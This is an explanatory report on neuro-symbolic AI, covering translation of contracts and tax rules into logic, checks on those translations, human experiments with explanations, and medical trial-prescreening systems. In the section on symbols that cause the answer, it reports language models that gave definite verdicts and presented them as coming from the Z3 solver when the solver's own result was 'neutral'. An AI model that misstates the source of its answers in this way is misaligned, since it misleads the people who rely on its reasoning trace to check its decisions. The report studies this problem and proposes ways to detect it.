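### When the text does not settle the question

Contracts are harder to translate than tax forms because they leave so much unsaid. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 400 pairs of statements from a dataset of confidentiality agreements by whether the first strictly implies the second. In 71 of them, earlier annotators had accepted a conclusion that did not strictly follow. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This does not imply that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the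 agreement, because the agreement might not state any. A lawyer may reasonably assume that it does, but someone must write that assumption down for a solver to use it.

Language models often add content that isn't in the source text when they translate it for a solver. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and continuing obligations, and the solver then treated these additions as part of the contract. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 74.5% accuracy when the verdict came from the solver. Human annotators agreed on only 81% of the pairs, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of interpretation.

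Wang and colleagues suggest that when a conclusion does not follow, a solver could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would make it follow, and a lawyer could decide whether to accept them. The output would then be a question the lawyer can answer, such as "Does this agreement state the purpose of disclosure?"

### What checking recovers

Mistakes that stop the program from running are the easiest to catch. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that called a nonexistent function, which was obvious as soon as the program ran. Three other translations ran and looked plausible but were wrong. In one, a check on whether someone had followed a rule came out true whatever the facts were. The researchers noticed these errors only later, while preparing the paper, by testing cases where the right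 and wrong rules would give different answers.

A program's correct answer is weak evidence that its rule is correct. Dou and colleagues kept a program as a reference if it ran and gave the correct answer, and people checked only a sample. A program with the wrong rule can easily pass this test on a yes-or-no question, much as a network can pass with a reasoning shortcut.

A program may give many right answers while parts of it remain untested. The sample returns that Han and colleagues used for repairs reached only 44% of the program's branches, the paths that depend on conditions such as marital status. The returns used for the final test reached about 73%, so GPT-6's perfect score does not show whether the rest are correct. The researchers therefore took 50 lines from Claude Opus 5.5's program and tried to prove that each matched a reference version for every possible input. They succeeded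 for 43. Of the other seven, six contained a mistake by the model, and in the seventh the reference was wrong, giving widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

Often there is no reference translation to compare a model's translation with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a method that works without one, using 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver looks for a situation in which the two logical versions give different results. If it finds one, at least one of the translations changed the meaning.

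The two logical versions can match even when the translation is wrong. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with high repayments *or* an unpaid court debt, but the model writes "and" instead of "or". The English version and the second logical version will then also contain "and". The two logical versions will match, but the system will approve applicants who have only one of the problems. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this mistake among several common errors. Another is reversing a rule, so that "everyone with a court debt is refused" becomes "everyone who is refused has a court debt".

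Checks like these can also direct people to the translations most likely to be wrong. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tests this on rules about who may see which records. A second language model and a set of fixed checks flagged about a tenth of the sentences for review (73 of 714), and these included about three-quarters of the errors (24 of 31). Using two different models as judges left only four errors undetected.

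Another option is to let the system decline to answer. In the study by Jurayj and colleagues, GPT-5 got 86 of the 100 tax cases right and 9 wrong when it was given human-written rules and examples of solved cases. When they accepted an answer only if two runs agreed, it got 84 right and 6 wrong. In a stricter check, GPT-4.1 also calculated the tax directly, without Prolog, and they accepted only matching answers. This removed all 8 of its wrong answers but also reduced the right ones from 87 to 47. At that rate, a bank would have to send about half of all applications to a clerk.

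None of these checks is certain to catch the wrong date picked from the employer's letter. Two runs could easily make the same mistake, and a test of the rule would find nothing wrong. A person would have to compare the date the model picked with the letter.

### Symbols that cause the answer

A log can explain a decision only if the facts and rules in it produced the decision. Yang's definition of an interpretable system includes this requirement. The system must have intermediate checkpoints that people can read without a separate tool, and changing a checkpoint must change the computation that follows.

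The date in the loan example passes this test. If a clerk changes it to 3 March 2024 and reruns the engine, the count rises from 3 months to 32 full months and the result becomes "eligible". The wrong date therefore caused the refusal, so the log is a faithful explanation, even though the bank should not have refused the loan.

Yang also argues that people need more than one checkpoint to trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it. In this case, the date is wrong, but the count of months is correct for that date and the rule is correct for that count, so the error must be in the reading of the letter. If one company supplied the language model and another the rule engine, the bank would know which one to contact.

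Some systems show readable logic that did not produce their verdict. Wang and colleagues prompted language models to classify contract statements by translating them into logic and running Z3, a widely used solver, on the translations. The researchers then ran Z3 themselves and compared the results. In 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, the model reported a definite verdict when the solver's was "neutral". (The highest figure falls to 28.6% when cases with invalid code are excluded.) The models had reasoned informally and presented the result as if it came from the solver. A reader who saw the formulas followed by a verdict would naturally assume that the verdict came from them.

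Accuracy scores do not show whether a model's verdict follows from its formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 83.0% of cases when it gave the verdict itself and in 74.5% when Z3 did, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the version whose formulas did not reliably determine the answer.

Developers can prevent this by limiting what each step can access. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a system at the German central bank that first extracts data from a document and then interprets them. The interpreting step has no access to the document, so it must base its result on the extracted data. The drawback is that this step cannot detect errors in the data. A bank can also test a finished system by replacing the engine's result with the opposite one. If the final message does not change, the engine did not determine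 it.

### A proof that computers have checked and nobody can read

A symbolic argument can be correct in every step and still be impossible for a person to follow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed within a week, which Rubinstein also confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

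Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the first version and less than three to read the second, though understanding either would take longer. The shorter version gives mathematicians a much better chance of working out why the hypothesis is true, but it does not make the result more certain, since the computer had already checked the longer one.

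Mathematicians can rely on a proof they have not read because they can read the statement it proves. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has a precise, agreed statement, and experts can check that the Lean version means the same thing. Decisions about people rarely have this advantage. Anyone can understand the bank's short rule, but a proof checker cannot establish when the applicant started her job. Marra and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols keep their intended meanings.

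The tax program lies between these two extremes. It is far too long for a taxpayer to read, and some results depend on chains of up to 30 calculations. But a taxpayer who wants to know why a deduction is smaller than expected needs only the calculations that lead to it. Each function corresponds to a line on the official form, so the taxpayer can compare it with the printed instructions.

### Turning an audit log into an explanation

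An audit log is meant for people who want to reconstruct what a system did, and it can serve them well without helping the person affected by the decision. Jurayj and colleagues are right that a logic program lets taxpayers and auditors inspect the steps that led to a result, and guarantees that the engine followed them. The bank's log has the same guarantee, but it would not help an applicant who received only the rule and the verdict.

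The most useful addition would be the source of each fact. If the refusal gives the date alongside the words it came from, "took up her present post on 1 September 2026", the applicant can see the mistake immediately. The quotation is easy to check even if nobody knows why the model chose it. Each rule should also cite the clause in the bank's policy that it translates, so that an auditor can compare the two.

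The bank should also leave most of the log out of the explanation. A solver can search a long log for a minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal, as in the formal explanations described earlier. A language model may invent a reason when it writes the message, so the bank can insert the engine's result into a fixed sentence instead. The message will sound less natural, but it will give the reason the engine used.

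The log is most useful for replaying the decision. Once the applicant points out the earlier date, a clerk can correct the fact, run the same rule again and approve the loan. The bank can then search its logs for other letters that mention two dates, and find people who received the same wrong answer but did not complain.

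## Experiments on whether people understand symbolic explanations

A printed rule or an audit log helps a loan applicant check a decision only if the applicant can follow it and notice when it is wrong. Marra and colleagues write that people can use a hybrid system's trace to correct its mistakes, but their section on interpretability reports no experiment with people. No published experiment seems to have tested a neuro-symbolic system and a purely neural one with the same participants. Researchers have instead tested learned rules, logic programs, simple models and explanations of opaque models, mostly with volunteers recruited online.

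### When learned rules help people and when they harm

The computer scientist Donald Michie called a machine learning program "ultra-strong" if people do a task measurably better after reading the rules it has learned. Muggleton and colleagues reported the first experiment to meet this standard in 2018. Participants classified new examples more accurately when they had read a logic program that a machine had learned from the training examples.

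Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then looked for cases in which learned rules make people perform worse, in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, and a program learned rules for winning it. One rule amounts to "make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none", where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty. A player with two pairs threatens to win in two places, and the opponent can block only one.

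An earlier program had learned a rule for the same situation without the idea of a pair. In effect, its rule was "make a move after which no reply can stop you from winning". This is also short and correct, but a person applying it has to imagine every possible reply. Ai and colleagues therefore set limits on a helpful rule's length and on how much a person must keep in mind while applying it. Compared with people who learned alone, those who learned with rules inside both limits played significantly better, and those who learned with rules outside them played significantly worse.

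The number of conditions in a rule is therefore a poor test of whether an applicant can use it. The bank's 30% rule is easy to state and apply. "We refuse if no combination of amount and repayment period would meet our policy" is also one sentence, but the applicant would have to try many combinations to check it.

### Shortening a logic program's explanation

A trace can often be made shorter without changing any of the results it explains. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of doing this. Suppose a program classifies a flower as scented if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves, and it needs water if it grows in water or mud. If every flower under consideration has spiky leaves, *removal* drops that condition. *Grouping* merges "water" and "mud" into "water or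 mud", since both lead to the same conclusion. If P is the program, m is the shortening and AS stands for the solver's answers, the shortened program must satisfy:

m(AS(P with F)) = AS(m(P) with m(F)), for every case F in the chosen set

The participants learned three invented rules, about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they studied two examples that met it, together with an explanation, and then classified six new cases without one. Each person saw one of four versions of the explanations:

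| Explanation | People | Accuracy compared with full version | Answer time compared with full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | – | – |
| Grouped | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Details removed | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Grouped and removed | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Shorter (p = 0.018) |

People who saw the grouped and reduced version were also faster than those who saw the grouped version, which suggests that removal made people faster. Removal alone had no significant effect, but an effect could easily go undetected in a group of 15. Confidence did not differ significantly between the four versions, so people who did better with a shorter explanation were not clearly more confident.

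The evidence for higher accuracy is weak. The overall test gave p = 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The two p-values for accuracy in the table appear to be uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups allow six comparisons, so a strict correction would lower the limit to 0.0083, which neither result meets. The groups were very unequal in size, and their sizes add up to 97, although the paper gives a total of 99. Saribatur and colleagues had no group without explanations and no neural system for comparison, so the experiment compares logical explanations with each other and can't show whether they work better than other kinds.

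Removal is also risky outside the laboratory, because the shortened program only has to agree with the original on the chosen cases. If none of a bank's past applicants had an unpaid court debt, removal could drop the condition "no court debt" from every explanation. The next applicant with such a debt would then be given the wrong rule.

### Rules compared with weights

A scorecard is also readable, but it uses weights instead of if-then rules. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared the two forms with 340 participants and about 27,600 trials. They trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. They then approximated each network with two simpler models: a decision tree with two or three levels, which supplied the rules, and a linear model with three or six weights. Participants saw rules, weights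 or a mixture, and in some trials they had to work from memory.

In the first task, participants predicted the network's output, where guessing would be right half the time. On mushrooms, with the explanation on the screen, participants given rules were right 78.7% of the time and those given weights 65.6%. On wine, participants given weights did better, but the reported advantage comes from the trials without the explanation (72.3% versus 63.9%). The researchers suggest that weights suit wine because its attributes have a more linear effect on the output. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may explain some of its success.

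Rules were harder to remember than weights. When the explanation disappeared, accuracy with rules fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine, while accuracy with weights did not change significantly. In earlier interviews with 24 students, some who tried to recall a tree mixed up its thresholds, while students with weights could manage by remembering which attributes counted for or against an output. This could be a problem for an applicant who is told a rule once over the telephone, but not for a clerk who has it on the screen.

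In the second, harder task, participants had to change one attribute so that the network's output changed. On wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules, and on mushrooms there was no significant difference. The stand-ins probably caused some of these failures, because a person could read the tree correctly and move an attribute just past its threshold without changing the network's output. The researchers' computer simulation of the participants also succeeded more often when it moved attributes further past the threshold. In a hybrid whose written rule makes the decision, the explanation shows the threshold the system actually uses, so people might do considerably better.

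The extra level in the tree and the extra weights made no significant difference, so trimming an already short explanation may achieve little. But the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the screen and the explanations. The results therefore describe people who could already read a small tree or a table of weights, which many bank customers may not be able to do.

### Predicting an image classifier

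With photographs, an explanation also has to show what each concept refers to. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the few internal features that are enough to reproduce an image classifier's output. It treats each feature as true or false, depending on whether its activity passes a threshold, and blurs parts of the picture until the feature switches off. The explanation highlights the part whose blurring switched it off.

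They tested these explanations on 465 people, who studied pictures along with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new pictures without any explanation. In a task about spotting a bias in how the classifier told huskies from wolves, people who had seen VisionLogic's explanations averaged 85%, compared with 68% for people who had seen none. In a task with otters and beavers, the averages were 98% and 89%. VisionLogic did significantly better than two older methods in that task, but the paper does not report a significant advantage over no explanation. In a third task, about the classifier's mistakes with two kinds of fox, VisionLogic's group averaged 84% and the group without explanations 86%.

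Some explanations were worse than none. With CRAFT, one of the older methods, the average on huskies and wolves fell to about 61%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which uninformative highlights made people worse at predicting a classifier. A bank that explains a correct decision poorly could therefore leave its customers with a worse idea of how it decides.

VisionLogic is weak evidence about whether people understand symbolic explanations, because the participants saw highlighted pictures rather than logical rules and the classifier was purely neural. The method may be more useful for showing people what a hybrid system's perception layer responds to.

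### Why a readable reason can make a wrong answer convincing

A person can be good at predicting what a system will do and still fail to notice its mistakes. *Over-reliance* means following a system's output when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied over-reliance in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

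In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Every version predicted the same price for typical apartments, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

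The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of the odd combination, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not, even though the weight on bathrooms caused the error. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made worse estimates than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, had much the same results.

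Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the strange floor plan because the weights gave them too much to take in. The length of the explanation seems to matter, since people who saw all eight weights were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none.

People also accept wrong advice about loans. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Most of them received advice from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, along with its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Some also saw an explanation: similar applications, SHAP scores, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. Cau and Spano deliberately included three applications that the model got wrong.

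| Model's advice | Stated confidence | Applications | Share of people who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 85% and 90% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 44%, 56% and 71% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 73% and 85% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

On average, people with advice made the right decision 52% of the time. Always following the model would have given them the right answer on five of the eight applications, or 62.5%. None of the four kinds of explanation improved accuracy significantly by the study's strict standard. The table combines people who saw different explanations with people who saw only the advice, so it shows how common over-reliance was but not how much of it the explanations caused. Most participants had little experience with loans, and professional loan officers might do better.

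Counterfactuals came closest to improving accuracy. They also widened the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice, which a bank would want. Yet people rated them harder to understand than SHAP scores. Cau and Spano cite another study in which the explanations people found easy to understand were also more misleading. A survey that asks customers whether an explanation is clear may therefore favour a less useful one.

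A readable reason can also direct attention to the part of a decision that is easiest to check. A clerk who reads "800 is more than 30% of 2,500" can quickly confirm the arithmetic and may think the refusal is sound without looking at the payslip, which shows an income of 2,800. Two known habits make this more likely. People tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect is why everyone with a model overestimated the unusual apartments. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how something works, and a short explanation can make them overestimate it more.

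### What reduces over-reliance

In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model. Those who then saw its weights were better at correcting its mistakes than people who saw them in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd floor plans. In the fourth experiment, some screens included a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

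Both remedies would work with the payslip hybrid. The bank could have the clerk type in the income from the payslip before seeing the network's reading, and flag any difference. This would lose much of the time the network saves, so the bank might do it only for refusals and a random sample of approvals. It could also automatically flag unusual cases, such as a reading well below the income the applicant declared. A warning based only on the network's confidence would be less reliable, since a network can misread a digit with high confidence.

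Another drawback of stated confidence is that, in the loan experiment, low values led people to reject good advice as well as bad. On one application, 56% of them overruled a correct recommendation. Stated confidence helps only if it is lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. Cau and Spano suggest letting people practise without the model first and see how often they are right, so that they can judge when to trust themselves.

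*Cognitive forcing* goes further by making people think before they can accept an answer, for example by showing the advice only after they have made their own decision. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance in decisions about nutrition. But according to Cau and Spano's summary, even participants who enjoyed thinking hard liked and trusted it less than ordinary explanations. If a bank let its staff choose the design, they might not choose the one that helps them catch the most mistakes.

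### The missing comparison between hybrids and neural networks

The closest thing to a direct comparison is Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network by hand. The network had only three units in its hidden layer, and the screen guided people through each multiplication and addition. Participants then had to say what the output would be if one input changed slightly. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried to answer correctly:

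| Model | Original output right | Output after the change right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

In each of the first two columns, people could get half of the answers right by guessing, so they had almost no idea how a small change would affect even this tiny network. Some spent more than half an hour calculating its output. The tree was much easier, but more than a third of people still made at least one mistake with it.

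The result supports using a small tree as a hybrid's reasoning layer, but it does not cover the perception layer, which is too large for anyone to work through. The inputs also had names like "a" and "b", so people could not use common sense to notice a strange answer, as a clerk could if the input were an income. The tree appeared as a diagram while the other two models appeared as worksheets, so it is hard to tell whether the model or its presentation produced the result.

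A direct test would give loan officers the same applications with either a hybrid's trace or a neural network's output and its best available explanation. The two systems would need to make the same decisions, including the same mistakes, so that only the explanations differed. Some mistakes should come from misreading a payslip, and others from following the bank's rule but ignoring something important, such as a guarantor. The trace should help officers catch the first kind, because it shows the wrong income, but it could make the second kind harder to notice, as the visible weights did with the apartments. The researchers would have to count both the mistakes officers catch and the correct decisions they overturn. They would also need a group that works without any system, because the people with no model made the best estimates for the strangest real apartment.

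## Medicine: what clinicians, patients and regulators need explained

Medical researchers have run some of the experiments that are missing in lending, testing explanations on the professionals who would use them. As in lending, different people need different explanations. Suppose a hospital's software recommends sending a pneumonia patient home. The doctor has a few minutes to decide whether the recommendation is wrong for this patient. The patient wants to know why going home is safe and which symptoms should bring them back. The developer wants to know whether the model makes the same mistake with many patients, and can spend weeks finding out. The regulator has to decide whether hospitals may use the software, and on what evidence.

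### How asthma came to lower the risk of death

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a readable model exposing a flaw. In the 1990s, researchers used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a program that learned if-then rules from the same records produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

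Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma.

Some invented numbers show why such a rule is dangerous. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary treatment, but only 8% die in intensive care. The records reflect only the 8% rate, because almost every patient with asthma got intensive care. A model trained on these records will predict the risk correctly as long as hospitals keep sending such patients to intensive care. If a hospital instead sends them home because the model rates them low-risk, the predicted risk will be far too low. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal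 this, since those patients got intensive care too.

The researchers rejected the neural network. It had been trained on the same records, so it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let them see the weight given to asthma.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model that also included some pairs of features, using records of 14,199 patients with 46 features each. The model ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86% of the time, compared with about 85% for a random forest, so the readable model was no less accurate here. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

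The points in this model are log-odds of death. If asthma contributed −0.3, it would multiply the odds by e^(−0.3), about 0.74, and lower a 10% risk to about 7.6%. A doctor can see the minus sign and set the contribution to zero. Deleting the asthma column before training would be less safe, because the model could learn much of the same pattern from related columns, such as wheezing.

The model did not show why asthma had a minus sign. Doctors had to supply the explanation about intensive care, just as a physician had to know why MYCIN's rule about tetracycline existed. The flaw was easy to spot because doctors have firm expectations about asthma, but they might have missed a misleading curve for an obscure blood test.

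### Heat maps and false reassurance

The asthma case is about finding a flaw in a model. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are much more doubtful about explaining single predictions to doctors, and argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot do this reliably and may give false reassurance.

Their main example is the heat map, which displays feature attribution scores on an image. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and the map highlights the lower left lung. That area may contain a cloudy patch, the edge of the heart and part of a rib. The map does not show which of these mattered or why. The doctor has to infer this, and will usually assume that the network responded to whatever a doctor would have looked for, so a wrong diagnosis can seem well founded.

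Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers validate their systems thoroughly, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data and on different groups of patients. Medicine already accepts this kind of evidence for drugs. As the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanation methods can help developers and auditors find patterns across many predictions.

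One reply is that validation can miss the kind of flaw that Caruana and colleagues describe. Other hospitals probably also send asthma patients to intensive care, so the model could pass a test on their data as well. A trial in which hospitals acted on the model's scores might reveal the problem, but only after patients had come to harm.

Another reply is that validation gives an average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. A doctor who knows that a system is right 90% of the time can't tell from that figure whether it is wrong about this patient. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians regarded explanations as essential for trust, particularly when their own judgement differed from the system's. This shows that clinicians want explanations, but not that explanations help them decide which judgement is right.

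Rudin's proposal to use a readable model works for tables of blood tests. For X-rays, the nearest equivalent is a hybrid or a concept bottleneck model whose concepts are medical findings, such as "fluid around the lung". Named findings close part of the gap that Ghassemi and colleagues describe, because the doctor learns what the network reported as well as where, and can look for the fluid. But the name may be wrong, as with the car that labelled pedestrians "red light", so developers would have to validate the findings separately from the diagnosis.

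### A biased model and 457 clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong recommendations. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each reviewed short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be the cause.

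The clinicians assessed some patients without help and others with predictions from either an ordinary model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see heat maps. With a biased model, the heat map highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

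Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These are the changes from that figure:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models harmed clinicians' performance far more than the ordinary models helped it. Heat maps reduced the harm only slightly, from −11.3 to −9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no model.

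This strongly supports Ghassemi and colleagues on heat maps, but it is weaker evidence about symbolic explanations. A heat map over the ribs requires the clinician to work out that the model is reacting to age, whereas the sentence "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" gives the bad reason directly, so more clinicians would probably object to it. But showing people a model's weights made them worse at correcting its apartment prices, so this advantage needs testing. The heat-map study is also limited because its participants read case descriptions online, without the patient in front of them or a colleague to ask.

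*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a smaller 2025 study by Nicolson and colleagues, found a similarly uncertain benefit from explanations. Sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, and their average error fell from about 23 days to 16 when they saw a model's estimates. It fell to about 14 when they also saw the model's explanations, which compared the image with typical examples, but this further drop was not statistically significant. Some sonographers did worse with the explanations than without them, so explanations can mislead some users even when the average error falls.

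### Hybrids that match patients to cancer trials

Several hybrids tested on medical records look for cancer patients who could join a clinical trial, rather than making diagnoses. The task suits a hybrid because a trial's entry criteria are already written as rules, while the facts about each patient are scattered through doctors' notes. Research coordinators normally do this work, called prescreening, by reading the records.

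*Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, the 2024 interim report of a randomised trial, describes a system that extracts information "through deep learning and symbolic AI techniques". This makes it a hybrid, but the phrase doesn't show how much the symbolic part contributes. The system looked for 13 common criteria, such as cancer stage, earlier treatment and biomarkers (tumour features that help determine which drugs will work). The researchers randomly assigned two coordinators to review blocks of 20 charts with or without the system's annotations, then compared their answers with those of two or three clinicians.

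The lead researcher summarised the final results for the trial (Parikh, in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*). They differ from the interim results in an important way:

| Measure | Interim, 74 patients | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of coordinators alone | 76.7% | 71% |
| Accuracy of coordinators with the system | 78.7% | 76% |
| Time per chart without the system | 43.9 minutes | About 37 minutes |
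| Time per chart with the system | 34.1 minutes | About 37 minutes |

After the interim analysis, the gain in accuracy became significant and the saving in time disappeared. Qian's paper, from May 2026, still cites the interim result as a substantial time saving. With 13 criteria per patient, a gain of five percentage points means getting about two more criteria right for every three charts. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the system alone was less accurate than the coordinators. It also says that Mendel.ai, a company that develops such systems, funded the study but had no role in the design or analysis.

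The average again combines opposite effects. The system raised coordinators' accuracy on biomarkers from 81% to 91%, but lowered it on performance status, a grade from 0 to 4 for how well a patient manages everyday activities. Parikh reports that staff did worse with the system when it was badly wrong, and did worse than the system alone when it was right but they were sceptical. Parikh attributes the lack of a time saving to coordinators spending less time looking for information but more time checking the system's work, which may have prevented some over-reliance.

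The researchers reported accuracy and time, which do not show whether the coordinators understood how the system reached its annotations or whether its symbolic part made the annotations easier to check. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some coordinators the same annotations without the reasons.

In a second study, which followed patients forward in time, a hybrid looked for candidates for a national prostate cancer trial. So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania presented the hybrid at an American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) symposium in October 2026. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026), it improved the workflow and increased the diversity of the patients considered eligible.

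University of Pennsylvania's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction* appears to be the public registration of the same study. It describes a system from Mendel.ai that ranks patients by how likely they are to qualify and lists the facts it extracted about each. The list gives a coordinator something to check, which a ranking alone would not. But the planned measures are efficiency, accuracy and diversity, and none of them tests understanding. The study also compares the new workflow with past results instead of a randomised control group, so other changes at the hospital could account for part of any improvement.

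The largest study reported a much bigger saving. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports that Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues tested a neuro-symbolic system for matching patients to trials on 3,804 patients. Median screening time fell from about 120 minutes of manual review to about 30, including review by clinicians. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of the 23,912 suggested matches, or about 75%. The study did not evaluate benefit to patients. The randomised trial's early saving disappeared with more data, so this 90-minute saving also needs a randomised test.

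### A rule engine that asks for missing facts

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes the system with the clearest division between neural and symbolic parts. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a short description of a patient and extracts seven facts, including age, performance status and four blood values. A rule engine then compares each fact with a fixed limit. The patient is eligible if every fact is present and within its limit. A patient aged 83, for example, fails because the age limit is 80.

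If a fact is missing or vague, the engine classifies the case as ambiguous and emails the doctor in charge of the trial to ask for it. The language model reads the reply, and the engine applies the rules again. An explanation such as "We cannot decide because the bilirubin result is missing" is useful because it identifies what would change the outcome, and the doctor can supply it. TrialTriage also treats a performance status without a number as ambiguous, which seems wise because the system in the randomised trial made coordinators less accurate on this criterion.

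Kern tested TrialTriage on 90 invented patients, each described in two or three sentences by one of three language models. TrialTriage classified all 90 correctly. Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of the cases with an average accuracy of 96.7%. They took 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 1.8 to 2.8 minutes for TrialTriage. Two of the reviewers overlooked that a patient was 83, an error a rule engine will not make if it receives the right age.

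At first, TrialTriage's engine accepted only the term "pancreatic adenocarcinoma", but some of the cases said "pancreatic cancer". In the set written by Grok 4, it disagreed with the answer key on more than half of the cases. Kern then changed the engine to accept both terms and ran the final test on the same cases, which gave the perfect score. Because the rules were written out, one change fixed the error for every patient. Yet a rule can be applied flawlessly and still reject people over a choice of words. These two terms were easy to reconcile, but real notes contain many more variations, and phase I cancer trials typically have more than 60 criteria.

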